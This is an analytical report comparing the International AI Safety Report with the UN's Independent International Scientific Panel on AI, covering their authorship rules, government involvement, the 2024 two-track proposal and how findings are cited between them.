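# How the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel's reports can complement each other

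## The two reports and who writes them

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a scientific assessment of what the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, the risks they pose and the methods for managing those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The UK government provides its secretariat, the staff who organise the work and support the authors. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) to report every year to all UN member states on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

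Full editions of the Safety Report came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN Panel published its first report, the Preliminary Report, on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced a comprehensive one for 2027. How far the two can support each other depends a good deal on their rules for who picks the authors, who settles the wording, and when a government can intervene.

### What a scientific assessment is

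A scientific assessment reviews existing research for people who have to make decisions. It covers what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody yet knows, and it includes no new experiments. Both AI bodies have worked under this limit from the beginning. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that launched the Safety Report, set the task of summarising the best existing research and identifying where more was needed. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, likewise gives the UN Panel a mandate to synthesise and analyse existing research.

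Neither body recommends policy. The UN calls this approach "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the reports address questions governments must decide without telling them what to decide. For instance, a report could cover how well tests before release detect dangerous capabilities in a model, but leave governments to decide whether the law should require such tests.

Governments commission assessments partly because few of them could do the work alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

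Timing is a further difficulty. The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel uses the same term for the same problem. An assessment can give a minister a dated statement of how strong the evidence is on each point, though it cannot remove the dilemma.

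Such reports also have a diplomatic use, because states that start from the same account of the evidence can spend their time on what to do about it. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) describes expert consensus as having become a critical part of international cooperation on new technologies. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the IPCC inspired the Safety Report in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and commentators often compare the UN Panel with the IPCC as well.

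In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes two conflicting requirements for designing a scientific assessment. Governments trust an assessment that reflects their own priorities and circumstances, while scientists trust one whose authors were free to report findings that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages the science, but no ministry uses reports written in complete isolation from governments. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was previously a party to this debate, representing a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

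### General-purpose AI and advanced AI

General-purpose AI means systems that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a letter, write computer code and answer a question about chemistry. Task-specific AI does one kind of job, such as predicting the structures of proteins, which is what AlphaFold does.

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a model that counts as advanced one year may be ordinary the next. The governments that launched the Safety Report spoke of "frontier AI", but the interim version of 2024 was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. In the two-track proposal it developed with Oxford researchers, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, also used "advanced" for the subject of the narrower report.

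The Safety Report deals with general-purpose AI, which the UN Panel also names as the main topic of its Preliminary Report. The two groups study largely the same technology but ask different questions about it. The Safety Report concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The UN Panel also examines how AI affects schools, farms, labour markets, human rights and children.

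### The two bodies side by side

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities, emerging risks and risk management of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain |
| Main publications so far | Interim version, May 2024; full editions, January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary Report, July 2026; first thematic brief, September 2026 |
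| Authors | A writing team of more than 30; more than 100 experts contribute in all | 40 members, serving three years in a personal capacity |
| Leadership | One chair, Yoshua Bengio | Two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Responsibility for the text | Ultimately the chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Link to governments | Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | General Assembly, and an annual presentation at the Global Dialogue |
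| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute, with staff at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with staff from other UN agencies |

Bengio is not the only person with a role in both reports, but the two are organized differently. For the Safety Report, he chooses the writers and is responsible for the result. On the UN Panel, he is one of 40 members, did not choose the others, and leads jointly with Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

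### How the Safety Report's authors work

At Bletchley Park, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The countries included the United States and China. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the report and promised to set up the secretariat. Even then, the UK government said the work would complement initiatives by the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

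In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the editorial rules. The chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, who writes it, and its content, including the wording. Because the field moves too fast to wait for journals, the writers may cite research that has not yet passed peer review, but only from high-quality sources. They must identify where experts agree and disagree, explain the reasons for any disagreement, and present the debate objectively.

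These rules formally applied to the two versions of the first report, the interim one of May 2024 and the full one of January 2025. The UK government intended to review them before any further edition. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, is a better guide to current practice. A team of more than 30 people, with two lead writers and several chapter leads, drafts the text. Specialists outside the team read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to senior researchers who advise on the whole report, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider all the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

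*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the report's Office of the Chair, credits over 100 independent experts with authorship. This overstates the number of authors, since the 2026 edition itself distinguishes the writing team from the larger number of people who advised and reviewed.

The description of who controls the report's content has changed slightly since 2024. The 2026 edition gives the writing team joint and full discretion over the content, under the chair's leadership, whereas the earlier rules mentioned only the chair's authority. Bengio still has ultimate responsibility for the report. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent his views, those of any other contributor, or those of the governments that supported the work.

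### How the UN Panel works

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. It asked the Panel for one report a year, plus thematic briefs (short reports on a single subject) when the members think them necessary. The members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington.

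Under the resolution, the members elect up to three vice-chairs and a pair of co-chairs, who must include someone from a developing country and someone from a developed one. They elected Bengio (Canada) and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting on 3 March 2026. The members can also form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

In the preamble, the Assembly limited the panel's activities to the non-military domain. The panel's reports therefore exclude weapons and other military uses of AI, but they can still cover other security issues. The Preliminary Report has a chapter on security and discusses criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. The Safety Report's 2024 rules contain no comparable exclusion, and the chair decides whether to cover military uses.

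The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how to govern AI. The UN Panel presents its annual report there. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the Preliminary Report came out. The Safety Report has been more loosely linked to the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley, and the organisers meant to showcase its 2026 edition at the summit in India.

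No single person has the final say on the UN Panel. Its members describe the Preliminary Report as a broad consensus and do not expect any one of them to endorse every point. How they reached that consensus is harder to establish. The resolution contains no rules of procedure, which Oweke attributes to governments failing to agree on detailed principles and settling for a vague text. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides how authors prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out such rules themselves.

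The Assembly was firmer on conflicts of interest. Its resolution requires full disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and throughout a member's term, but disclosure does not remove a conflict. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports links to donors who had financed AI developers.

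Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, raise the more basic objection that the panel has not yet explained how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. That objection is difficult to answer while the panel's rules of procedure are missing, whereas readers of the Safety Report can at least look up who makes which decisions.

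### Where governments have a say

| Step | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The governments at Bletchley agreed to support it; the UK commissioned the chair | The General Assembly created the panel and set its mandate |
| Nomination | Governments nominate advisers, not writers | Governments may nominate candidates; individuals may also apply |
| Appointment of authors | None: the chair appoints them | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
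| Comments on drafts | Government nominees comment; the chair decides what to do with the comments | The resolution provides no such step |
| Approval of the text | None | None |

The governments that commissioned the International AI Safety Report were those the UK chose to invite to the Bletchley summit. The invitations also largely determined which countries would later have a seat on the report's Expert Advisory Panel. Every UN member state could take part in the decision to create the UN Panel.

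Nomination means something different in each body. The Safety Report's government nominees are advisers, and many are serving officials. The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes France's national coordinator for AI and the chief scientific adviser of the UK's technology ministry, as well as university professors from Brazil, China and India. That list had 30 countries, and the American nominee was a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The February 2026 edition names 29 countries, and the United States is not among them.

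A government that nominates someone to the UN Panel is proposing an author. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to such nominations, but he drew up the list himself from an open call. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the call brought more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency (the ITU) and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not apply.

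Governments have the most power over the UN Panel when they appoint its members, which they did publicly in a General Assembly vote in February 2026. The United States representative criticised the selection as nontransparent and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments don't vote on the Safety Report's writers, so they have had no comparable occasion to object to them by name.

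The positions reverse once drafting starts, because governments have a regular channel for commenting on the Safety Report through the Expert Advisory Panel. Under the 2024 rules, the panel's members met at least twice for each report and gave feedback on drafts. The chair and the secretariat sought agreement among them, and the chair decided if that failed. A nominee who still disagreed with the near-final version could have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio and colleagues do not mention this option when describing the 2026 review, and they stress that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

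The UK also provides the secretariat. UK officials collate the nominees' comments, coordinate the edits and, under the 2024 rules, advise the chair on whom to recruit as writers. They don't decide the content, but they are closer to the drafting than any other country's civil servants. The UK has agreed with the participating countries to continue in this role until they settle on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

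The UN Panel's co-chairs, by contrast, may update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear the views of member states. Governments can use these sessions to say what they want the panel to study, as China did at the time of the appointments, calling for capacity-building to be a core issue. The resolution does not provide for governments to see a draft at these sessions. The UN secretariat gives logistical and administrative help, and substantive support when members request it. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The resolution lists independence as a guiding principle but does not prohibit such a review.

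Neither report needs a government's approval before publication. This is the largest departure from the IPCC, where government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* included a council of member states that could amend the annual report and approve it, if necessary by a two-thirds majority, but the final resolution has no such council. During the negotiations, Oweke recalls, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited link to the panel for administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence.

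A government that has agreed to a report's wording cannot easily disown it later, and the Oxford proposal for a council was meant partly to encourage this kind of political commitment. No state has agreed to the wording of either AI report, so neither carries this commitment. But approval and extensive review take time. By Oweke's figures, an assessment cycle lasts six to seven years at the IPCC and about three at IPBES. A report on AI that took even three years would describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

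Governments still control whether the UN Panel continues. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the panel originated. Member states can therefore decide on the panel's future in the same year it publishes its first comprehensive report, though this gives them no control over any particular finding.

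## Why two reports were proposed, and what was built instead

In the summer of 2024, the Safety Report had a one-year mandate and existed only as an interim version. UN member states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, whose drafts included a scientific panel on AI. Nobody had settled how the two efforts would relate. In July, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a closed workshop on the question. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) grew out of that workshop and set out the two-track proposal. Governments would help write a broad UN report, while independent scientists would write a separate annual report on advanced AI.

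The paper has 24 authors, who did not all agree with every point. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had been a writer on the Safety Report.

### Why one report could not do everything

The argument starts from an ideal assessment, which would appear at least once a year, meet a high scientific standard and cover every important issue that AI raises. It would use current data and perspectives from around the world. It would stay neutral on policy, and policymakers everywhere would accept it. Pouget and colleagues think each aim is difficult on its own, and that pursuing one tends to set back another.

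Scope is the clearest case. Many governments worry more about missing the economic benefits of AI than about the dangers of the most advanced systems. According to the paper, these include China and France as well as low-income countries. If a report covers only advanced AI, these governments may conclude that their concerns come second, and without their support its findings may lead to little action. But adding their topics makes the report slower to write and gives governments more to disagree about. The United Kingdom and the United States might then object that the added topics dilute the discussion of risk. A mild version of this disagreement had already arisen over the interim Safety Report, when Ireland's nominee recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative".

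A second conflict is between up-to-date evidence and scientific caution. Official assessments have usually relied on peer-reviewed papers and government data. But AI researchers often publish important work before peer review, and companies hold much of the latest information about what their models can do and how people use them. A report based only on journal papers will therefore describe older systems. To use other material, writers have to check it themselves and deal with companies that have commercial and legal reasons to be selective about what they share. Doing this every year is a lot of work, even for a narrow report.

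Independence also conflicts with political acceptance, as Oweke observed. Officials accept findings more readily if they took part in the drafting, but their participation slows the work and brings political interests into the text. The risk of political influence is greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, such as when a report gives probabilities for future scenarios. Pouget and colleagues point to accusations that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

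They conclude that no single organisation, including the UN, is likely to satisfy all these demands in one process. They show that the aims compete, but not how much of one a report must give up to gain another. The older bodies they use for comparison are an imperfect guide to that trade-off, because science moves more slowly in fields such as radiation than in AI.

### What governments do in three older bodies

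The main design question for the UN report was how much governments should do. Pouget and colleagues compared three UN-linked bodies that give governments quite different roles.

At the IPCC, scientists divide into working groups on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to limit it. They write a long technical report from peer-reviewed literature. Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This procedure produces strong political support, and governments use the findings directly in national and international policy. But the cycle is long, and participating countries need considerable money and expertise.

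At IPBES, the biodiversity body, governments help decide the objectives, scope and outline of each assessment before the writing starts. They also approve the summary at the end, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. Working groups form and dissolve as needed. Authors can use government reports, publications by non-profit organisations, and the knowledge of indigenous and local communities. Pouget and colleagues believe this flexibility has made the assessments less consistent and less relevant to policy. A 2019 review suggested that IPBES should do more to engage strategic stakeholders.

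The third body, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), has scientists from 31 countries. Governments provide data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the final text. The General Assembly receives the reports directly and passes resolutions acknowledging them, which adds to their authority. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR deliberately avoids both safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology. An AI panel with a broad mandate has to deal with economic questions from the start.

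The paper recommended that the UN aim for something like the IPCC, but said this might be too ambitious. Similar bodies have not gained the same influence, and the IPCC itself has struggled with growing politicisation.

### The two-track proposal

Under the proposal, scientists and policymakers would write the UN report together over several years, and it would cover a wide range of risks and benefits. The negotiations would be useful in themselves, because the officials involved also take part in other international forums and work on policy at home.

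The report on advanced AI would come out at least once a year, and an international group of independent academics would control its text. Governments might endorse the questions it addressed, but would have little further input. The academics would then be freer to write about uncertain matters such as forecasts, which governments could easily politicise. In these respects the report would resemble the Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues also wanted it to include more countries and to have a permanent home and long-term funding, none of which the UK process could then offer.

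The paper considers having the UN run both processes but advises against it, because the UN would have to spread its resources over many more issues and had no secretariat with the technical knowledge of the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). A political process in the same organisation could also compromise the independence of the scientific one.

The two reports would still need to coordinate, but "without creating overdependence". If the independent report had to wait for a UN process, delays at the UN would hold it up, and its authors might be pressed to match their findings to the UN's. If the UN relied on the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, governments that had no part in that report could feel excluded and reject the UN's conclusions too. The paper therefore suggested fairly loose forms of coordination, such as a memorandum of understanding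 and shared advisers.

### What member states created

When the paper appeared in August 2024, the plan for a UN report every several years already conflicted with drafts of the Global Digital Compact, which proposed annual assessments. Member states kept the annual schedule in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain over the following year.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the first negotiating text, dated 19 March 2025, which proposed two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, who would also serve in a personal capacity. The resolution of August 2025 set up a single panel of 40 experts instead. Neither version gave governments a part in writing the report.

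| | Two-track proposal, 2024 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | UN report every few years; independent report at least yearly | Both appear yearly |
| Governments and the text | Co-write the UN report; at most endorse the questions for the other | Approve neither; comment on Safety Report drafts |
| Subject | UN: many risks and benefits. Independent report: risks of advanced AI | Similar division, with more overlap |
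| Countries involved | UN: all member states. Independent report: more than the UK process had | UN: all member states. Safety Report: nominees of 29 countries |
| Home | UN, and a permanent international host for the other report | UN, and a UK secretariat until countries agree on a long-term home |

Two of the main differences between the proposed reports, speed and government co-authorship, had largely disappeared. The UN Panel wrote its Preliminary Report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. This was much faster than Pouget and colleagues expected of a UN process, but it does not refute their argument, because they expected delay mainly from governments taking part in the drafting. Governments did not help draft this report.

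If the argument is right, the disadvantage should appear elsewhere, possibly as a lack of depth. The Preliminary Report says it covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. In its findings by domain, science, health, education and agriculture together take up about two pages, and the economy about one. A panel working to such a short deadline might have produced a thin report under any design, so the comprehensive edition planned for 2027 will be a fairer test.

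Political acceptance is another consideration. The General Assembly created the UN Panel without a vote, but the United States later objected to how the UN had selected the members and to ceding authority over AI to international bodies. Two of the 40 members are nevertheless American. It is far from clear that co-authorship would have won the United States over. If the text had needed approval by consensus, as IPCC summaries do, a government opposed to the whole exercise could have held it up.

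The UN Panel's structure is closest to that of UNSCEAR, the model that the proposal considered less suitable for AI. The General Assembly appoints the scientists, and no government approves what they write. Governments have even fewer formal tasks than at UNSCEAR, because the General Assembly resolution contains no procedure for them to supply data, commission reports or review drafts. They do have the sessions with the co-chairs, and a UN transcript shows that the Assembly has held one with Ressa and Bengio. The UN Panel has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If governments accept that offer, they could gain a role similar to commissioning reports at UNSCEAR.

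### The differences that remain

The UN Panel still covers a wider subject, but its first report focuses more on advanced AI than the proposal would suggest. Tucker and colleagues complain that it emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. Pouget and colleagues had feared that a scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on AI risks, but the first report does not support that fear.

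The emphasis may not last. Tucker and colleagues note that it matches the research interests of some of the UN Panel's most prominent members, and they ask for an explanation of how the members chose and ranked their topics. Without one, new members could shift the balance after February 2029 and readers wouldn't know why. The Safety Report's narrower remit makes it a more predictable source on advanced AI.

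The two efforts differ more in how much detailed technical work they can do. The Safety Report has a writing team of more than 30 people, with support from a government institute that specialises in advanced AI. The UN Panel's 40 members include leading AI researchers, but they are unpaid and must cover many more subjects. Three people from United Nations University help the Panel with editing and drafting, and nine staff from UN bodies act as rapporteurs. This fits the proposal's concern about technical depth at the UN, although the problem seems to be the experts' limited time more than a lack of expertise.

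The UN Panel has a stronger claim to represent the world, because all member states had a part in creating it. But the Safety Report gives its smaller group of governments more to do. Their nominees comment on drafts and, according to the UK government, "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This is closer to the engagement Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN process than anything the resolution requires of member states.

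### Arguments for a single UN report

Pouget and colleagues preferred two reports, but they wrote that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option. Member states created something closer to this fallback than to the IPCC-style process the paper recommended, so it is reasonable to ask whether the second report is still worth having.

The best reason for a single report is that most countries do not belong to the smaller initiatives. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cites the World Economic Forum's finding that 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. A ministry with few AI specialists would also find it easier to follow one annual report than to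 compare two.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of United Nations University makes a related case in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. She thinks any worldwide commitment on AI harms first requires global technical consensus, and that a universal panel is the way to build it. She also suggests that the UN Panel could draw on evidence from outside, using data from observatories run by organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO to compare risks between countries. A universal panel would therefore still depend on specialised outside work, and the Safety Report could provide some of it.

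Morse and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for combining speed and political support in one body. One of those colleagues, Trager, was also a core contributor to the earlier two-track proposal, which split the work between two organisations. The later plan divides it within the UN instead. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would publish a report and a later update, and could release drafts without waiting for government review. An expert committee would then combine the results into an annual report.

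Governments would act through the council of 40 states, which would approve the choice of experts and vote on the annual report. A two-thirds majority would be enough to adopt the report, and any member could add a dissenting footnote. The paper also suggests making the UK AI Security Institute vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, which would allow "the integration of the two reports, if so desired".

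This plan avoids the main weakness of consensus, because one government could not block the report. It is less convincing as a way to win political acceptance, because if the council outvoted a country with a leading AI industry, that country would have little reason to treat the report as authoritative, and a footnote might only record its refusal. The UN would also still be short of time and technical staff unless other institutions gave it a lot of support.

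### How independent a UN panel should be

Even people who want a strong UN report disagree about how close it should be to governments. Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN Panel's value comes from its independence from states and industry. That independence has some formal protection. As UN experts on mission, the members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the members on content.

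Tucker and colleagues consider this insufficient. They want the UN Panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding that no donor can link to a particular output, and a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate. Most of these measures would take little time away from writing, so they could make the panel more independent without slowing it down. This suggests that the trade-offs are less rigid than the two-track proposal implies.

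Supporters of strong government involvement have a different worry, that governments will ignore a report they had no part in. The proposal itself took this view of the UN's role. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited link between governments and the panel. Governments could also be involved without approving the text. Fournier-Tombs describes systems in which governments assess risks in their own countries and report the results to the UN, as they do for epidemics at the World Health Organization. Countries then contribute their own knowledge and take some responsibility for the results, but have no power over the panel's wording.

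National reports vary in quality, some arrive late or incomplete, and countries apply the same method in different ways. They suit questions about how AI affects a country's schools or labour market, where its government is likely to have better information than an international panel. They would add little on advanced AI, since most countries cannot assess the most capable models themselves. The better argument for involving governments in that area is still political.

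In its commentary, the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any UN arrangement will do much good. It argues that representative bodies that work by consensus cannot keep up with a fast-changing technology, that the UN cannot enforce its decisions, and that funding is uncertain. It also sees a tension between producing the best research on AI safety and serving a wide range of UN development goals.

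The prediction about speed looks too pessimistic, because the Preliminary Report came out less than a year after the resolution. The point about enforcement applies more to international agreements than to a scientific report, which only has to inform governments. The concern about mixed purposes is stronger, since the two-track proposal gave a similar reason for keeping a separate report on advanced AI.

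### Whether the Safety Report is still needed

Supporters of the Safety Report were calling for it to continue before the UN Panel existed. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, said in a UK government press release that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term in the general interest". Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that Bengio pledged continued support for such reporting on 20 February 2026, when the General Assembly had appointed the UN Panel but its members had not yet met. Both speakers were close to the report, since Bengio chairs it and France, when Chappaz spoke, was about to host the summit where his team presented it.

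The original case for the Safety Report has weakened, because a yearly report by scientists that needs no government approval is no longer unusual. The UN now describes its own report in much the same terms. It called the Preliminary Report "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". That is defensible if "global" refers to the UN's membership and the emphasis is on opportunities as well as risks, but a reader could easily conclude that no comparable work existed.

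The remaining argument is for specialisation. A dedicated team can follow advanced AI in more detail than a panel that must also report on agriculture, culture and children's rights. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report already cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report on progress in AI capabilities. Without the Safety Report, the Panel's members would have to review more of that progress themselves or rely more on material from developers, which Tucker and colleagues think the Panel already uses too heavily.

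Having a second group of scientists examine the same evidence under different rules also has some value. Each report has its own editorial process, so an error or a political compromise in one need not appear in the other. This benefit depends on the two groups reaching their judgements separately, so it will be smaller if the same people lead both or if one report mainly repeats the other.

Pouget and colleagues advised keeping the UK-led process going until other processes were established. The UN Panel is not yet at that point. It has published only a preliminary report and one thematic brief, and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in 2027. Ending the Safety Report before then would leave governments dependent on a body whose long-term form they have not decided.

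## How findings pass from one report to the other

The UN Panel could save a lot of work by using what the Safety Report's team has already reviewed. The two-track proposal assumed that the Panel would do this. The UN would benefit from the Safety Report's technical depth, and the connection would increase the report's political influence. But the Panel's members would still have to decide which findings to trust, and readers would need to know where those findings came from.

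### From a question to a citation

Suppose the UN Panel wants to explain how well pre-release tests predict an AI model's behavior in use. Its members ask the Safety Report's team what the research shows. The team sends its findings, lists the studies behind them and says how strong the evidence is. Panel members then read the most important studies and look for any the team missed. They either adopt the finding and cite it, or reach a different conclusion and explain why.

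The Safety Report is public, but a specific request from the United Nations panel can direct the team's attention to something it might otherwise pass over. The Panel's Preliminary Report notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also not suit local patterns of use, for example if a scam in East Africa involves mobile money and local languages. The Panel could ask the Safety Report's team how well safeguards work outside English, and the next edition might then contain evidence that the Panel could not easily gather itself.

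Findings can also pass from the Panel to the Safety Report. The Panel describes machine translation from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with 7 to 9 million speakers, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Safety Report could use examples like this to show where a model's average test scores are misleading.

Checking takes the most time. Oweke points out that the long assessment cycles of the IPCC and IPBES leave room for extensive review of drafts, but the UN Panel has to report every year. Its thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, so a mistake carried over from the Safety Report would be more likely to go uncorrected in a brief than in an annual report.

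If the Panel leaves a finding out, it should explain why. Its mandate excludes military subjects, and it interprets this exclusion to cover the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies wherever the military domain is involved. Without an explanation, a government that finds such a risk in the Safety Report but not in the UN report may conclude that the Panel's scientists rejected the evidence, when they had no mandate to discuss it.

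### A memorandum of understanding

Pouget and colleagues suggested formalising this exchange through a memorandum of understanding, a written and usually non-binding agreement on how two organisations will work together. The UN would publicly request the narrower report every year as an input to its own work, and the two sides could agree in detail how the UN would use the findings. The memorandum would also show outsiders that both organisations took the partnership seriously.

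The UN Panel and the Safety Report do not appear to have a standing arrangement for passing findings to each other. In its FAQ, the United Nations calls the Panel's position among existing initiatives "distinct and complementary", but mentions neither the Safety Report nor any arrangement with it. The FAQ contrasts the Panel's work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", which does not describe the Safety Report well, since it has already had two full editions. Panel members can informally ask the Safety Report's writers questions, but this is much weaker than a standing request for the report.

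Some looser formal links exist. The UN nominates a member of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, according to the UK government, and can comment on drafts through that member. This does not oblige the UN Panel to do anything with the published report. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) states that the governments that signed it at the AI Seoul Summit intend to use assessments such as the Safety Report to guide their policies "where appropriate". It applies only to those governments and predates the UN Panel by more than a year.

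Australia and the UK have already signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety to share information on emerging capabilities, risks and ways of testing AI systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute at the time, so a new institution can be part of such an agreement before it is fully established.

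A memorandum between the two AI reports would be harder to arrange. Some member states might object if a UN body formally requested a report that they had no part in and whose secretariat the UK provides. Bengio would also be on both sides of the agreement.

The UN Panel could get much of the practical benefit by publishing its own rules for using outside assessments. Tucker and colleagues already want it to publish how it assesses evidence, and those rules could include a page on the Safety Report. However, the Safety Report's team would not have committed to anything, such as answering the Panel's questions by a certain date.

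### What the UN Panel took from the Safety Report

For now, findings pass from one report to the other through ordinary citations. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report lists the 2026 Safety Report twice among its more than 380 references, as numbers 10 and 21. The first entry links to the report's website and is cited once. The second links to a copy on a preprint server and is cited six times.

| Claim in the Preliminary Report | Entry | Other support |
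|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities continue to improve because of new training techniques and more computing power at the time of use | 10 | The next sentence cites measurements of the trend |
| Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earlier than many experts had predicted | 21 | None |
| Without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers | 21 | None in that passage |
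| Alignment concerns arise where the behaviour of AI diverges from human goals and values | 21 | None |
| Policymakers must decide on too little evidence or risk deciding too late | 21 | None |
| Governance instruments are fragmented, concentrated in companies and insufficient | 21 | The Panel's own inventory, and another source for part of the claim |
| Malicious users can exploit open models, for example to generate malware | 21 | A second source in the same citation |

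Most of these uses are minor. The Olympiad result is public record, and the definition of alignment could have come from a textbook. On more technical subjects, such as models that deceive people or recognise when they are being tested, the Panel mostly cites individual studies. Its members may have found some of those studies through the Safety Report, but the references don't show whether they did.

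The evidence dilemma is the most important idea the Panel took from the Safety Report. It appears in the executive summary, at the end of the section on measuring AI, and in the chapter on governance, but only the governance chapter cites the Safety Report for it. The Panel's website also presents the problem as a crucial challenge for decision-makers, without naming a source.

The missing citations matter more for people who read in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish. When the report came out, the website offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. The summary has no numbered references, so those readers could not have learned from it that the idea came from another assessment.

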